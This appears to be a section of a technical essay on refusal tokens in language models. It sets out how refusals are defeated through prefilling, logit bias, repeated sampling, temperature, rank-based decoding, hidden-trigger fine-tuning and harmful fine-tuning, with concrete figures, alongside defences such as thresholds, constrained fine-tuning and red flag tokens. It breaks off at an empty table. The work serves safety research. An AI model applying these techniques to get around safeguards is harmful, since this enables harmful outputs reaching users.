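The restriction covers only unfinished replies. A developer can still send Claude a conversation that contains complete replies Claude never wrote, followed by a new user message. Anthropic calls this full-turn prefilling, describes it as less powerful than forcing an unfinished reply, and continues to test for it. Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable to it than Opus 4.5.

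The difference between the two kinds matters for a model with a refusal token because, after a complete inserted reply, the template opens a new assistant turn and the model decides again in the first position. An attacker can fill the conversation with earlier respond tokens and harmful answers, which may make another respond token more likely, but the model still has to generate it. The provider can still read that token's probability and apply its threshold.

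Removing prefilling makes premise 2 false for one route of attack, but the model is still as likely to continue a harmful opening if it produces one. An attacker who can only write requests will therefore look for wording that gets the model to write that opening itself, as the optimised strings do.

When a provider withdraws prefilling, developers also lose a way to set the format of a reply, skip introductions and keep a character consistent in role-play. A provider that wants to keep those uses could check the refusal probability first and accept forced text only for requests that pass.

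None of these restrictions apply to someone who has downloaded the weights. The only protection left is what was trained into the model, for example through recovery training, and that person can remove it by retraining the model.

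## Changing the odds of the token

Prefilling lets a user choose the first token of the reply. Someone without that access can change the odds of the model's choice, or repeat the request until an unlikely token comes up. How well a refusal token withstands these methods depends on who can adjust its logit and on whether the software samples the token or applies a threshold.

### What a bias does to the odds

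Let $z_r$ be the refuse token's logit and $S$ the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits. At temperature 1, the token's probability is $p = e^{z_r}/(e^{z_r}+S)$. Its odds, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else, are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{e^{z_r}}{S}$$

A bias $b$ on the refuse token changes only the numerator:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{e^{z_r+b}}{S} = e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

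The bias multiplies the odds by $e^b$, however the model divides the remaining probability. (At temperature $T$, the factor is $e^{b/T}$.)

A refuse token with a probability of 98% has odds of 49 to 1. A bias of −5 multiplies them by 0.0067, which leaves odds of 0.33 to 1, or a probability of about 25%.

| Bias | Odds multiplied by | Token that starts at 98% | Token that starts at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
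| −2 | 0.135 | 87% | 99.3% |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 25% | 87% |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.2% | 4% |

Making the model more confident in its refusals offers little protection. If training raises the refusal probability from 98% to 99.9%, the attacker needs only three more units of bias, and OpenAI allows up to 100.

Operators have good reasons to want the same control. Jain and colleagues added a bias of 4 to the refuse tokens for two categories of request that their model refused too rarely. This raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.943, close to the 0.946 they got with a threshold. A bias of 4 multiplies a token's odds by about 55, enough to raise its probability from 2% to 53%. A negative bias would make the service less cautious, so the token's security depends on who can set the bias.

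If a provider offered logit bias but rejected any bias on the refuse token, developers could still lower that token's probability by raising other logits, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Raising every other logit by 5 has the same effect as lowering the refuse token's by 5, and raising a few of them has part of that effect. A safer design computes the decision from the model's own logits and applies the developer's biases only from the second position on.

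### Sampling the decision or applying a threshold

Even without a bias, an attacker can repeat the request. If each draw refuses with a probability of 98% and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one non-refusal in 50 tries is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Some interfaces make repetition easy. OpenAI's reference page lists an option that returns up to 128 replies to a single request, though models differ in which settings they support. With 128 independent draws, the chance rises to about 92%.

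Raising the sampling temperature can also make a non-refusal more likely. If the refuse and respond tokens share all the probability, a temperature of 2 reduces the odds of refusal from 49 to $\sqrt{49} = 7$, and its probability from 98% to 87.5%. Six tries would then be more likely than not to include a non-refusal. Jain and colleagues used the same rescaling to make the token's probability a better estimate of how often the model refuses. On one measure, the average gap between predicted and actual rates fell from 0.13 to 0.08. An operator can therefore use rescaled probabilities to choose a threshold, but sampling from them would make the decision easier to defeat.

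With a fixed threshold, the software does no random sampling, so the same input gets the same verdict however many times it is submitted. The computation can still vary slightly between runs, and OpenAI does not guarantee identical results even when a developer fixes the random seed. This variation can change a verdict only if the probability is very close to the threshold.

Nucleus sampling works almost like a threshold. The software samples only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set level. If that level is 95%, a refuse token with a probability of 98% is the only candidate, so the model always emits it.

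A threshold makes the choice of token deterministic, but the software still samples the text that follows, and the model that Jain and colleagues trained occasionally answered after a refuse token. A provider can prevent this by sending a fixed refusal whenever the refuse token's probability exceeds $T$, though the user then gets a less helpful explanation.

A threshold also makes mistakes repeatable. Suppose the model gives the refuse token a probability of 0.4 for a harmful request. With sampling, the model would refuse two times in five, but with a threshold of 0.5 it never would. An attacker who finds such a request can reuse it or share it, and it keeps working until the provider lowers the threshold or changes the model.

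### Rewording the request

A threshold gives the same verdict only for the same input, and a new wording is a new input. To get past the threshold, the wording has to lower the logarithm of the refuse token's odds by at least

$$m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{T}{1-T}$$

For a token with a probability of 98%, this margin is 3.9 with a threshold of 0.5 and 6.1 with a threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold widens the margin an attacker must overcome, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could optimise a string against the refusal tokens directly, as existing attacks do with ordinary response openings.

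How quickly an attacker can find a good wording depends on what each attempt reveals. If the interface reports token probabilities, the attacker can see from one attempt that a new wording has lowered the refusal probability from 98% to 97%, then keep that change and look for another.

If the interface hides the probabilities but the software samples the decision, the attacker has to estimate the refusal rate by counting. Telling a 2% rate of non-refusals from a 3% rate takes about 3,800 tries with each wording, at 95% confidence and 80% power. If the software instead applies a threshold of 0.5 and the probabilities stay hidden, a wording that lowers the refusal probability from 98% to 60% still gets a refusal, so the attacker can't detect progress until a wording succeeds. Using a threshold and hiding the probabilities therefore gives more protection than doing either alone.

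### One token or many wordings

A refusal in ordinary words is harder to suppress because it can begin in several ways. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request by opening with "I" 90% of the time, "Sorry" 5% and "Unfortunately" 3%, all of which lead to refusals, and with words that lead to an answer the other 2%. If an attacker bans "I", the other openings keep their relative probabilities, so the model still refuses 80% of the time. The attacker has to ban all three words to remove the refusals. If the model instead opens with an explicit refusal token 98% of the time, banning that token removes every refusal that begins with it.

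Banning a word also takes more than one entry. OpenAI explains in its help article that a word with a leading space can be a different token from the same word without one, and that a banned word can reappear with different capitalisation or split into smaller tokens. The model may also use a synonym. In one of the article's examples, a model discouraged from writing "pot" might write "saucepan".

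Real refusals vary less than this. The models that Qi and colleagues tested began nearly all of their refusals with "I". Varied wording is therefore mostly a protection that developers could add through training.

The explicit token is easier to protect than an ordinary refusal. A provider can reject the refuse and respond tokens in a developer's text and leave them out of any reported probabilities. Jain and colleagues recommend part of this, writing that users of a programming interface should not have access to the respond token. Nobody loses a useful feature, because the tokens have no other purpose. A provider can't do the same with "I" or "Sorry", because developers need ordinary words. To protect an ordinary refusal from logit bias, the provider would have to remove that setting or ignore it at the start of the reply.

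Output formats pose a similar problem. A developer can require every reply to follow a fixed data format, and the software that enforces it in effect applies a huge negative bias to every token that would break the format, including those that open an ordinary refusal. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes an exception that lets the model refuse an unsafe request anyway. The response then carries the refusal in a separate field, where the developer's program can detect it. Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models always leaves this field empty, so a program that checks only this field would miss every refusal from Claude.

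A provider can also apply a threshold without adding a special token. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, compare the probability of openings that refuse with the probability of openings that agree. For one opening of each kind, such a comparison has the form

$$s(x) = \ln P(\text{refusing opening} \mid x) - \ln P(\text{agreeing opening} \mid x)$$

If the openings are a refuse token and a respond token that share all the probability, $s(x)$ is the logarithm of the refuse token's odds. The method does not require the model to write anything, and it stores the computation for the shared text, so it takes only about as long as producing a first token. An ordinary refusal is therefore almost as easy for a provider to read as an explicit token, if the chosen openings represent how the model actually refuses and agrees. The explicit token's main advantage is that the provider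 can reserve it.

### What commercial interfaces allow

OpenAI and Anthropic now give developers very different amounts of control over a token's odds. The table compares OpenAI's reference page and its guide to the GPT-6 models with Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents the interface for software written for OpenAI's models.

| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias | −100 to 100, on supported models | Ignored |
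| Reported token probabilities | Up to 20 tokens per position; on GPT-6 models, only with reasoning off | Ignored |
| Temperature | 0 to 2; on GPT-6 models, only with reasoning off | Effectively fixed at 1 from Claude 4.7 on |
| Share for nucleus sampling | 0 to 1; on GPT-6 models, only with reasoning off | Fixed at 0.99 from Claude 4.7 on |
| Replies per request | Up to 128 | 1 |

OpenAI lets developers switch off reasoning on only three GPT-6 models: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. An unofficial reference, *OpenAI Chat Completions*, lists logit bias as causing an error on OpenAI's reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2, but does not cover GPT-6.

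Anthropic's interface ignores a logit bias, so a developer who sends one gets a normal reply and no error message. Version 1.0 of the company's Python library, released on August 20, 2026, also dropped the temperature and nucleus sampling settings from the functions that send messages to Claude.

When the temperature is fixed, nobody can raise it to make an unlikely opening more common, but a cautious developer also can't lower it to make refusals more consistent. If a model with these settings gave a refusal token a probability of 98%, it would still let through about one request in 50. At 99% or above, nucleus sampling would leave the refusal token as the only candidate, so repeating the request would not change the decision.

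### Rank and probability

Someone who has the model's weights doesn't need to sample the next token. The model ranks every possible next token by probability, and a program can pick any of them. A token's rank is then what matters.

A token can have a very low probability and still rank near the top. Suppose a recovery-trained model has just read the forced opening of a harmful answer. It gives a refusal word a probability of 0.999 and a word that continues the answer 0.0005, which makes the continuation the second most likely token. Sampling would choose the continuation about once in 2,000 tries, so the model looks safe in an ordinary test. But a program that picks from the highest-ranked tokens can choose it every time.

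Vega and Singh (2026), in *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, showed that this happens in practice. Models trained on recovery examples ranked refusals highest after a forced opening, but harmful continuations were still among the top-ranked tokens. Vega and Singh selected those harmful tokens at each step and extracted harmful content from models on which ordinary prefilling no longer worked.

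The training formula suggests why this happens. Recovery training uses the error $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token. For any other token $j$, the gradient of that error with respect to its logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z_j} = p_j$$

Training pushes each wrong token down in proportion to its probability. Once the harmful continuation's probability has fallen to 0.0005, the push on it is only 0.0005, even if it is still the second most likely token. The error is almost zero by then, and it does not reward the model for ranking thousands of harmless words above the harmful one.

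Vega and Singh argue that training should also match the ranks in the distribution that the recovery examples are meant to teach. Their method, PRESTO (short for "prefill attention stopping"), does this indirectly through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. During training, PRESTO penalises the model for attending to the forced harmful text. A model that largely disregards this text should make predictions closer to those it would make from the request alone, so a harmful continuation should be less likely to rank highly.

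Across three open models, PRESTO cut the mean score under the rank-based attack by a factor of up to 4.7 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how fully and usefully a reply answers a harmful request. That is a large gain, but it is the best case, and the ratio doesn't show how much risk remains. Falls from 0.94 to 0.20 and from 0.24 to 0.05 are both reductions by a factor of about 4.7, but the first leaves a much less safe model.

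A hosted service is vulnerable in this way only if it shows developers the likely next tokens and lets them choose which one comes next. A provider that offers prefilling can prevent this by hiding the probabilities, though ordinary prefilling would still work.

Rank matching could not protect a refusal token itself. In a model trained to open every reply with either "refuse" or "respond", the respond token always ranks near the top, usually second when the refuse token is first. Training cannot push the respond token far down without destroying the two-way choice that the design depends on.

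## Training the token away

Fine-tuning affects every later reply, unlike prefilling and logit bias, which affect one reply at a time. Training on examples that answer harmful requests makes the refuse token less likely, and how quickly this happens depends on how much of the training acts on the first position.

### Why the opening changes fastest

Lyu and colleagues point out that training pushes hardest on unlikely tokens. The same is true when someone trains a safe model on harmful answers. Suppose the model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability $p$ of 0.001, and gives a typical later word a $p$ of 0.7 once the answer is under way. The errors, $-\ln p$, are 6.9 and 0.36, and the pushes on the words' logits, $1-p$, are 0.999 and 0.3. Training therefore acts hardest on the opening, where the model usually refuses.

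Qi and colleagues measured this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful requests and answers. The error and the gradient were much larger at the first few positions, and the model's predictions moved furthest from the original there. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. These are 2024 results on an older, small model, but later models also lose their refusals this way. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports harmful fine-tuning of five open code-writing models. Their average attack success rate on three sets of harmful coding requests rose from 52% to 95%.

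Training on harmless examples can do similar damage by accident. Qi and colleagues suggest that a chat model is likely to open ordinary replies with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help", while a customer's examples often begin directly with the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first few tokens, which may also disturb the model's refusals. When they trained Llama-2 on Samsum, a set of chat summaries, the attack success rate reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

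Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They kept the first ten updates small, a common technique called warm-up, and otherwise trained as usual. The attack success rate after training on Samsum fell from 23.4% to 3.8%. Warm-up did not help with the 100 harmful examples, where the rate was 88.9% without it and 89.4% with it.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight newer chat models by fine-tuning them on only harmless data. Of these versions, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than their original model. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects harmfulness from the activations, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

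At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. At the last token of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its reply, the 84 weakened models kept a median of only 38% of the original separation. The other models kept 87%. The information that a request is harmful was therefore still present, but it was weaker at the position where the model would compute the probability of a refusal token.

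Even there, harmful requests mostly scored higher than harmless ones, so a new cut-off would separate them. With the original cut-off, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the weakened models. If a refusal token's probability behaves the same way, a threshold copied from the original model would miss many harmful requests, but a provider could undo some of the damage by lowering the threshold $T$ after each fine-tuning job.

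### Guarding the first few positions

If training mainly damages the opening, a provider can restrict how much the opening may change. Qi and colleagues replace the usual training error with

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln\frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_0$ is the original model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the protection at position $t$. Its effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

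$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (P_\theta/P_0)^{\beta_t}}$$

The two models start out identical, so $w_t = 1$ and training proceeds as usual. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the original model, $w_t$ shrinks and further training raises the token's probability less. A larger $\beta_t$ makes this happen sooner. The table shows $w_t$ for the three strengths that Qi and colleagues chose.

| Position in the reply | $\beta_t$ | $w_t$ when a token is 10 times likelier | $w_t$ when a token is 100 times likelier |
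|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Second to fifth | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| All later | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

They combined this with warm-up, because without it the first few updates can do damage before the protection takes effect. In their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rates were all below 2% before training.

| Training data | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, constrained training | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
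|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Examples of an obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Examples with a hidden trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Samsum (chat summaries) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Before training, Llama-2 scored 25.5 on GSM8k, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the gain from training. It added little safety there, since ordinary training with warm-up scored 41.6 with an attack success rate of 2.9%. On the other two harmless datasets, warm-up alone was also almost as safe as the full method. The constraint is therefore mainly useful against harmful data, but a provider that can't tell which jobs are harmful has to apply it to all of them. The loss in score also varies by model. With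 the constraint, Gemma-7B-1.1-IT lost nothing on GSM8k, and its attack success rate after training on harmful examples fell from 81.6% to 1.9%.

Qi and colleagues also tried the same strength at every position. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ throughout, harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 86.2%. With $\beta_t = 2$ throughout, the rate was 0.5%, but the GSM8k score fell to 2.1. Only varying the strength by position kept the model both safe and trainable, and Qi and colleagues could do this because they knew which positions to protect. This is the strongest argument for concentrating a safety decision. Spreading safety deeper into the reply helped less against this attack, as their recovery-trained model still had an attack success rate of 55.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmful examples.

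A refusal token leaves only one position to protect, but the settings above would protect it poorly. Suppose the respond token has a probability of 0.02 on a harmful request and training raises it 25-fold, to 0.5. With $\beta_1 = 0.5$, $w_1$ is still 0.33, so training would keep raising the probability. With $\beta_1 = 2$, $w_1$ would be 0.003. A provider could also leave the first position out of the training error. The customer's examples would then change the token's probability only indirectly, through parameters that all positions share.

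### Guarding particular words

The constraint has worked less well on newer models. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, 2026) compared it with their own method, PACT, using training data that was 90% GSM8K problems and 10% harmful examples. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with GSM8K accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary training | Qi and colleagues' constraint | PACT |
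|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.5% (81.7%) | 80.0% (56.0%) | 29.5% (80.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% (75.6%) | 78.5% (77.6%) | 0.0% (75.8%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.0% (75.7%) | 42.5% (78.6%) | 14.5% (79.8%) |

Qwen trained with the constraint became unsafe and was no better at maths than before training, when its accuracy was 56.6%. The constraint depends heavily on warm-up, so differences in the training setup may explain part of the gap from the 2024 results.

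PACT protects a list of tokens at every position. Wang and colleagues compared a chat model with its base model on refusals, and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant", but also a comma. During fine-tuning, PACT penalises changes in the relative probabilities of these 50 tokens and leaves the rest of the vocabulary mostly free. This addresses the collapse they observed in these tokens' logits at the first four positions under ordinary training.

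The choice of tokens contributed less than the paper's title suggests. With news classification as the task, a penalty on the whole vocabulary gave an attack success rate of 73.0% on HarmBench. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the rate only to 69.0%, and giving more weight to the more important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The biggest drop, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference the model must match. The original model is less likely to refuse partway through a harmful training answer, which makes it a poor reference there. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the original model makes without the request as input.

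Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, propose a simpler guard called safety token regularisation. They take a few words from typical refusals ("I", "cannot" and "can't") and penalise any change in those words' logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\big(z^{0}_{t,k} - z^{\theta}_{t,k}\big)^2$$

Here $n$ is the length of the training reply, $z^{0}_{t,k}$ is the logit of safety token $k$ at position $t$ in the original chat model, and $z^{\theta}_{t,k}$ is the same logit in the model being trained. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is.

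They tested it with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. These are the shares of harmful replies after training, with the larger of two LoRA sizes for the Alpaca results:

| Model and training data | Before training | LoRA alone | Protecting "I" | Protecting "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca (harmless) | 0.0% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
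| Llama 3, Alpaca (harmless) | 1.4% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2, 100 harmful examples | 0.0% | 62.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3, 100 harmful examples | 12.7% | 47.3% | 13.5% | 7.7% |

Protecting both words on Llama 3 lowered the last figure to 4.0%. Each update took about a third longer than with LoRA alone, and the model learned the Alpaca data almost as well. On commonsense questions, where LoRA became unstable at larger sizes, the penalty raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%.

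Bach and Tran also applied the penalty to randomly chosen tokens, and this improved safety too. The penalty may therefore preserve refusals partly by keeping the whole model close to the original, whichever words it protects. They call the mechanism uncertain and acknowledge that constraining tokens may not be enough for comprehensive safety. The method also ties the new model to the original's safety behaviour, which is a drawback for a customer who needs stricter behaviour.

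For a refusal token, the penalty would have to cover both decision tokens. Suppose the refuse token has a logit of 5 and the respond token has a logit of 1, so the model refuses with 98% probability. If the penalty holds the refuse token at 5 but training raises the respond token to 9, the probability of refusing falls to 2%. The provider would still have only two logits to protect, and would know in advance which ones they are.

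### When the token survives and the refusal does not

All these guards preserve the model's tendency to start refusing. Whether that keeps it safe depends on what comes after the start. Let $H$ be a harmful answer and $R$ an opening refusal. The probability of harm is then

$$P(H \mid x) = P(R \mid x)\,P(H \mid x, R) + P(\neg R \mid x)\,P(H \mid x, \neg R)$$

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and gives a harmful answer in 1% of those cases and in 90% of the others. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 2.8%. If fine-tuning raises the 1% to 70% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to about 70%. The model still opens with a refusal 98% of the time, so a guard that checks only the opening would not detect the change.

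Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, showed on both open and commercial models that fine-tuning can leave the opening refusal in place while the text after it complies. If the same kind of training were applied to a model with an explicit refuse token, the token would still appear, but it would no longer control or predict what the model does next.

The same separation can arise unintentionally. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 coding model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then gave it 110 harmful requests. The probability of an opening refusal stayed above 0.3 on all of them, but the model still went on to produce harmful content in 83 cases, including 22 of the 32 where that probability was above 0.9. Here the refusal failed in the later text before it failed in the opening, the reverse of what Qi and colleagues saw on Llama-2. Which part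 of a refusal fails first must therefore depend on the model or the data.

Tian and colleagues then measured how much it helps to protect the start of the reply. Their method, SAFEHOLD, adds two penalties to the customer's training error, both computed on eight harmful requests that the provider chose. One, called anchoring, penalises any change in the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply. The other trains the model to produce every token of a standard two-sentence refusal. The table shows average attack success rates across five models and three sets of harmful coding requests.

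| Protection during harmful fine-tuning | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| Anchoring the first position | 71.9% |
| Anchoring, plus training on the first refusal token | 61.7% |
| Training on the whole refusal, without anchoring | 43.3% |
| Anchoring, plus training on the whole refusal | 23.1% |

Protecting the first token position alone removed less than a quarter of the successful attacks. Stronger anchoring didn't reliably help. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 77% to 47% at medium strength but rose to 92% at high strength. Training on the whole refusal helped more, but the best result still needed both methods.

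The full method did not make the models refuse safe prompts more often. They refused 2.7% of the safe prompts in XSTest on average, compared with 4.3% for the original models. But the method depends on the balance between its two penalties. Halving or doubling the weight on the refusal raised the average attack success rate on all five models. The refusal used in training also has no end marker, so this penalty doesn't teach the models to stop once they have refused.

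### A fine-tuning service and a downloaded model

On a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies the examples and the provider controls everything else, so the provider can add any of these penalties to the training error. It can also remove harmful examples before training. *GradShield* (2026) reports that such filtering cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7%, even when every harmful answer began with "I", as most refusals do.

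The provider can also test the finished model before anyone uses it. The provider has to generate complete replies and judge them, because a test based only on the first token would have passed the Qwen coding model on many of the requests it went on to answer. Even a thorough test can miss behaviour that depends on a secret phrase. In Qi and colleagues' hidden-trigger experiment, the fine-tuned Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it.

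With an explicit token, the provider can also send a fixed refusal in place of whatever the model writes after the token, so any harmful text the model has learned to write there never reaches the user. To get harmful text through, fine-tuning then has to change the token itself, which is the part the provider can guard most tightly.

The provider could go further and let the original model choose the token, using the fine-tuned copy only for requests that pass. Kazdan and colleagues tested a related defence, in which the original model writes the first 15 tokens of each reply. With this defence, the success rates of attacks that work by removing the opening refusal fell to roughly their levels before fine-tuning. With a refusal token, the original model would have to produce only one token, and the customer's training could not alter that decision.

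This arrangement would make premise 2 false for fine-tuning, but it would require running two models. Customers with good reasons to change refusals, such as a hospital that needs frank answers about overdoses, could no longer do so. The original model might also pass a request whose harmful meaning depends on information that only the fine-tuned copy was trained on.

None of this protects downloaded weights, because whoever holds them chooses the training error and can leave out the penalties, the filter and the test. Before releasing the weights, the developer can only try to make them resist retraining. *Token Buncher* (2025) tested several such defences against harmful reinforcement learning, and they stopped working within 50 training steps. The paper's own defence lasted throughout its tests, but it targets reinforcement learning, and someone with the weights can use another method.

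For such a model, premise 2 is true whether or not it has an explicit token. Llama-2-7B-Chat had no refusal token, and six updates removed most of its refusals. An explicit token could hardly make removing them much easier, but the protections it makes possible all depend on a provider that controls the training or the software.

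## Checking at every position instead of only the first

A provider that controls the software can also check for harm more than once. The usual design doesn't recheck a refusal token's decision later in the reply, so the weakness may come from using the token only once rather than from relying on a single token.

Suppose each check misses 10% of harmful replies. Two checks that make their mistakes independently would miss only 1%, but two checks that fail on the same replies would still miss 10%. A later check may catch what the first one missed because it can use the text the model has written since. Extra checks also add false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a harmless reply 0.01% of the time, and these errors are independent, then checking all 500 positions of a reply flags about 4.9% of harmless replies.

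### How the red flag token works

In *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) train a chat model to predict a red flag token wherever its own text is harmful. They use one of the spare special tokens already in the model's vocabulary. Users can't enter it, and the provider's software can remove it from a reply before anyone sees it.

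The training uses harmful requests $x$ with harmful answers $h$, and harmless requests $x'$ with ordinary replies $y'$. For each harmful answer, it picks a random position $i$, usually near the start, and inserts the token there. The training error has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}} + D_{\text{after}} + 8\,D_{\text{harmless}}$$

The first part makes the token more likely at every position of the harmful answer from a minimum $k$ up to $i$:

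$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flag}} = -\sum_{j=k}^{i} \ln P_\theta(\text{flag} \mid x, h_{<j})$$

The second part is a KL divergence between the model in training, which has the token in its context, and the original model $P_0$, which doesn't:

$$D_{\text{after}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(h_{\ge i} \mid x, h_{<i}, \text{flag}) \,\|\, P_0(h_{\ge i} \mid x, h_{<i})\big)$$

It trains the model to continue after the token exactly as it would have without it. The third part does the same for harmless conversations, and has the largest weight:

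$$D_{\text{harmless}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(y' \mid x') \,\|\, P_0(y' \mid x')\big)$$

A refusal token is meant to change the text that follows it, whereas $D_{\text{after}}$ trains the model not to let the red flag token affect that text. The token therefore only flags a reply, and the provider's software has to do any blocking. The model also keeps its ordinary refusals, because no part of the training error pushes it to refuse more or less often.

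When $k$ is zero, the sum includes the position right after the request, so the model also learns to judge the request itself. Xhonneux and colleagues got better results this way than by training the token only at position $i$. But this also makes the token more likely when the model is already refusing, so they set $k$ to 16 for one of their three models to reduce the effect.

### Reading the probability

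The software doesn't wait for the model to produce the red flag token. It flags a reply if the token's probability exceeds a threshold $T$ at any position:

$$\max_t P_\theta(\text{flag} \mid x, y_{<t}) > T$$

Xhonneux and colleagues set the threshold $T$ to 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and to 0.01 for a Mistral model. At a probability of 0.001, ordinary sampling would produce the token about once in a thousand tries, so the method depends on software that reads the probabilities. A provider would also have to find a new threshold for each model.

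They therefore assume that the provider can inspect the logits and text before sending anything to the user, who can't see the logits or weights. Some of their tests give the user more access, such as the ability to prefill replies or use a fine-tuning service. When a user prefills a reply, the software also checks the safety token's probability at every position of the prefilled text.

As with a refusal token, the provider has to read these probabilities before applying any logit bias. A bias of −10 would apply at every position and would lower a probability of 0.9 to about 0.0004, which is below the threshold for Llama.

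### The first position against every position

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a version with the token only at the first position, following the design of Jain and colleagues. They attacked both versions with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. An attack failed if the model refused or the token's probability exceeded the threshold.

The version that checks every position stopped nearly all attacks that used prefilling or repeated sampling (up to 16 tries per request). The version that checks only the first position was marginally worse. The gap was larger for attacks that append an optimised string to the request.

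These results make sense because the software could read the token's probability at the first position, and neither prefilling nor repeated sampling changes that probability. An optimised string, however, is part of the request, so it can mislead the model before the reply starts. A later check then has an advantage because it can use the harmful answer itself.

When the provider applied a threshold to the probability, checking one position was nearly enough against both prefilling and sampling attacks. The paper's description of flagging only at the beginning as "significantly less efficient" for detecting harm is therefore too strong for these two attacks.

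The fine-tuning test gives better support. Xhonneux and colleagues stored what the model had learned about the token in a LoRA module. They fine-tuned the original Llama model on about 100 harmful examples, as a malicious customer might, and then added the module to the fine-tuned model. The version that checks every position still detected most harmful replies with few false alarms, while the version that checks only the first position performed poorly. Combining the module with a second one, trained to help the model resist attacks, gave a better balance than either alone.

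One possible explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the signal of harm at the first position, as Cao and colleagues found with harmless fine-tuning. If harmful fine-tuning does the same, a check at that position loses much of its evidence, while later checks can still use the harmful text. Xhonneux and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they ran the fine-tuning comparison on only one small model.

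They trained on single exchanges, but the token also worked in longer conversations. When they combined 50 harmless chats with 50 harmful requests, the token's probability on harmful text did not decline, even with about 2,000 tokens of conversation.

The evidence comes from three small open models, and optimised strings still defeated many of the checks. The method also needs more tuning than a single refusal token, because the three weights, the positions and the threshold all affect the result. Anyone who has the model's weights can leave out the software that reads the token. Xhonneux and colleagues warn against using the method as the only safety layer in critical applications.

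### Starting the assistant's turn again

*Any-Depth Alignment* describes a way to check replies at intervals without retraining the model. At each checkpoint, the provider's software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far and adds the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. The model then computes its next token as though it were starting a new reply, which is where ordinary safety training has the most effect. Any harmful text already in the reply remains in the model's context.

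The method has two versions. In the lookahead version, the model writes up to 20 more tokens on the copy. If they contain a refusal, the software sends that refusal to the user and stops the reply. Otherwise it throws the copy away and the original reply continues.

The probe version writes nothing. It takes the model's activations $a$ at one of the inserted tokens and computes

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

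where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on harmful and harmless replies. This is a linear probe, and the chat model's own weights don't change.

The table gives results for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The first two columns of figures show how often each defence refused or flagged a reply after a 500-token harmful opening. The last column shows how often it did so on XSTest's safe prompts with no attack.

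| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
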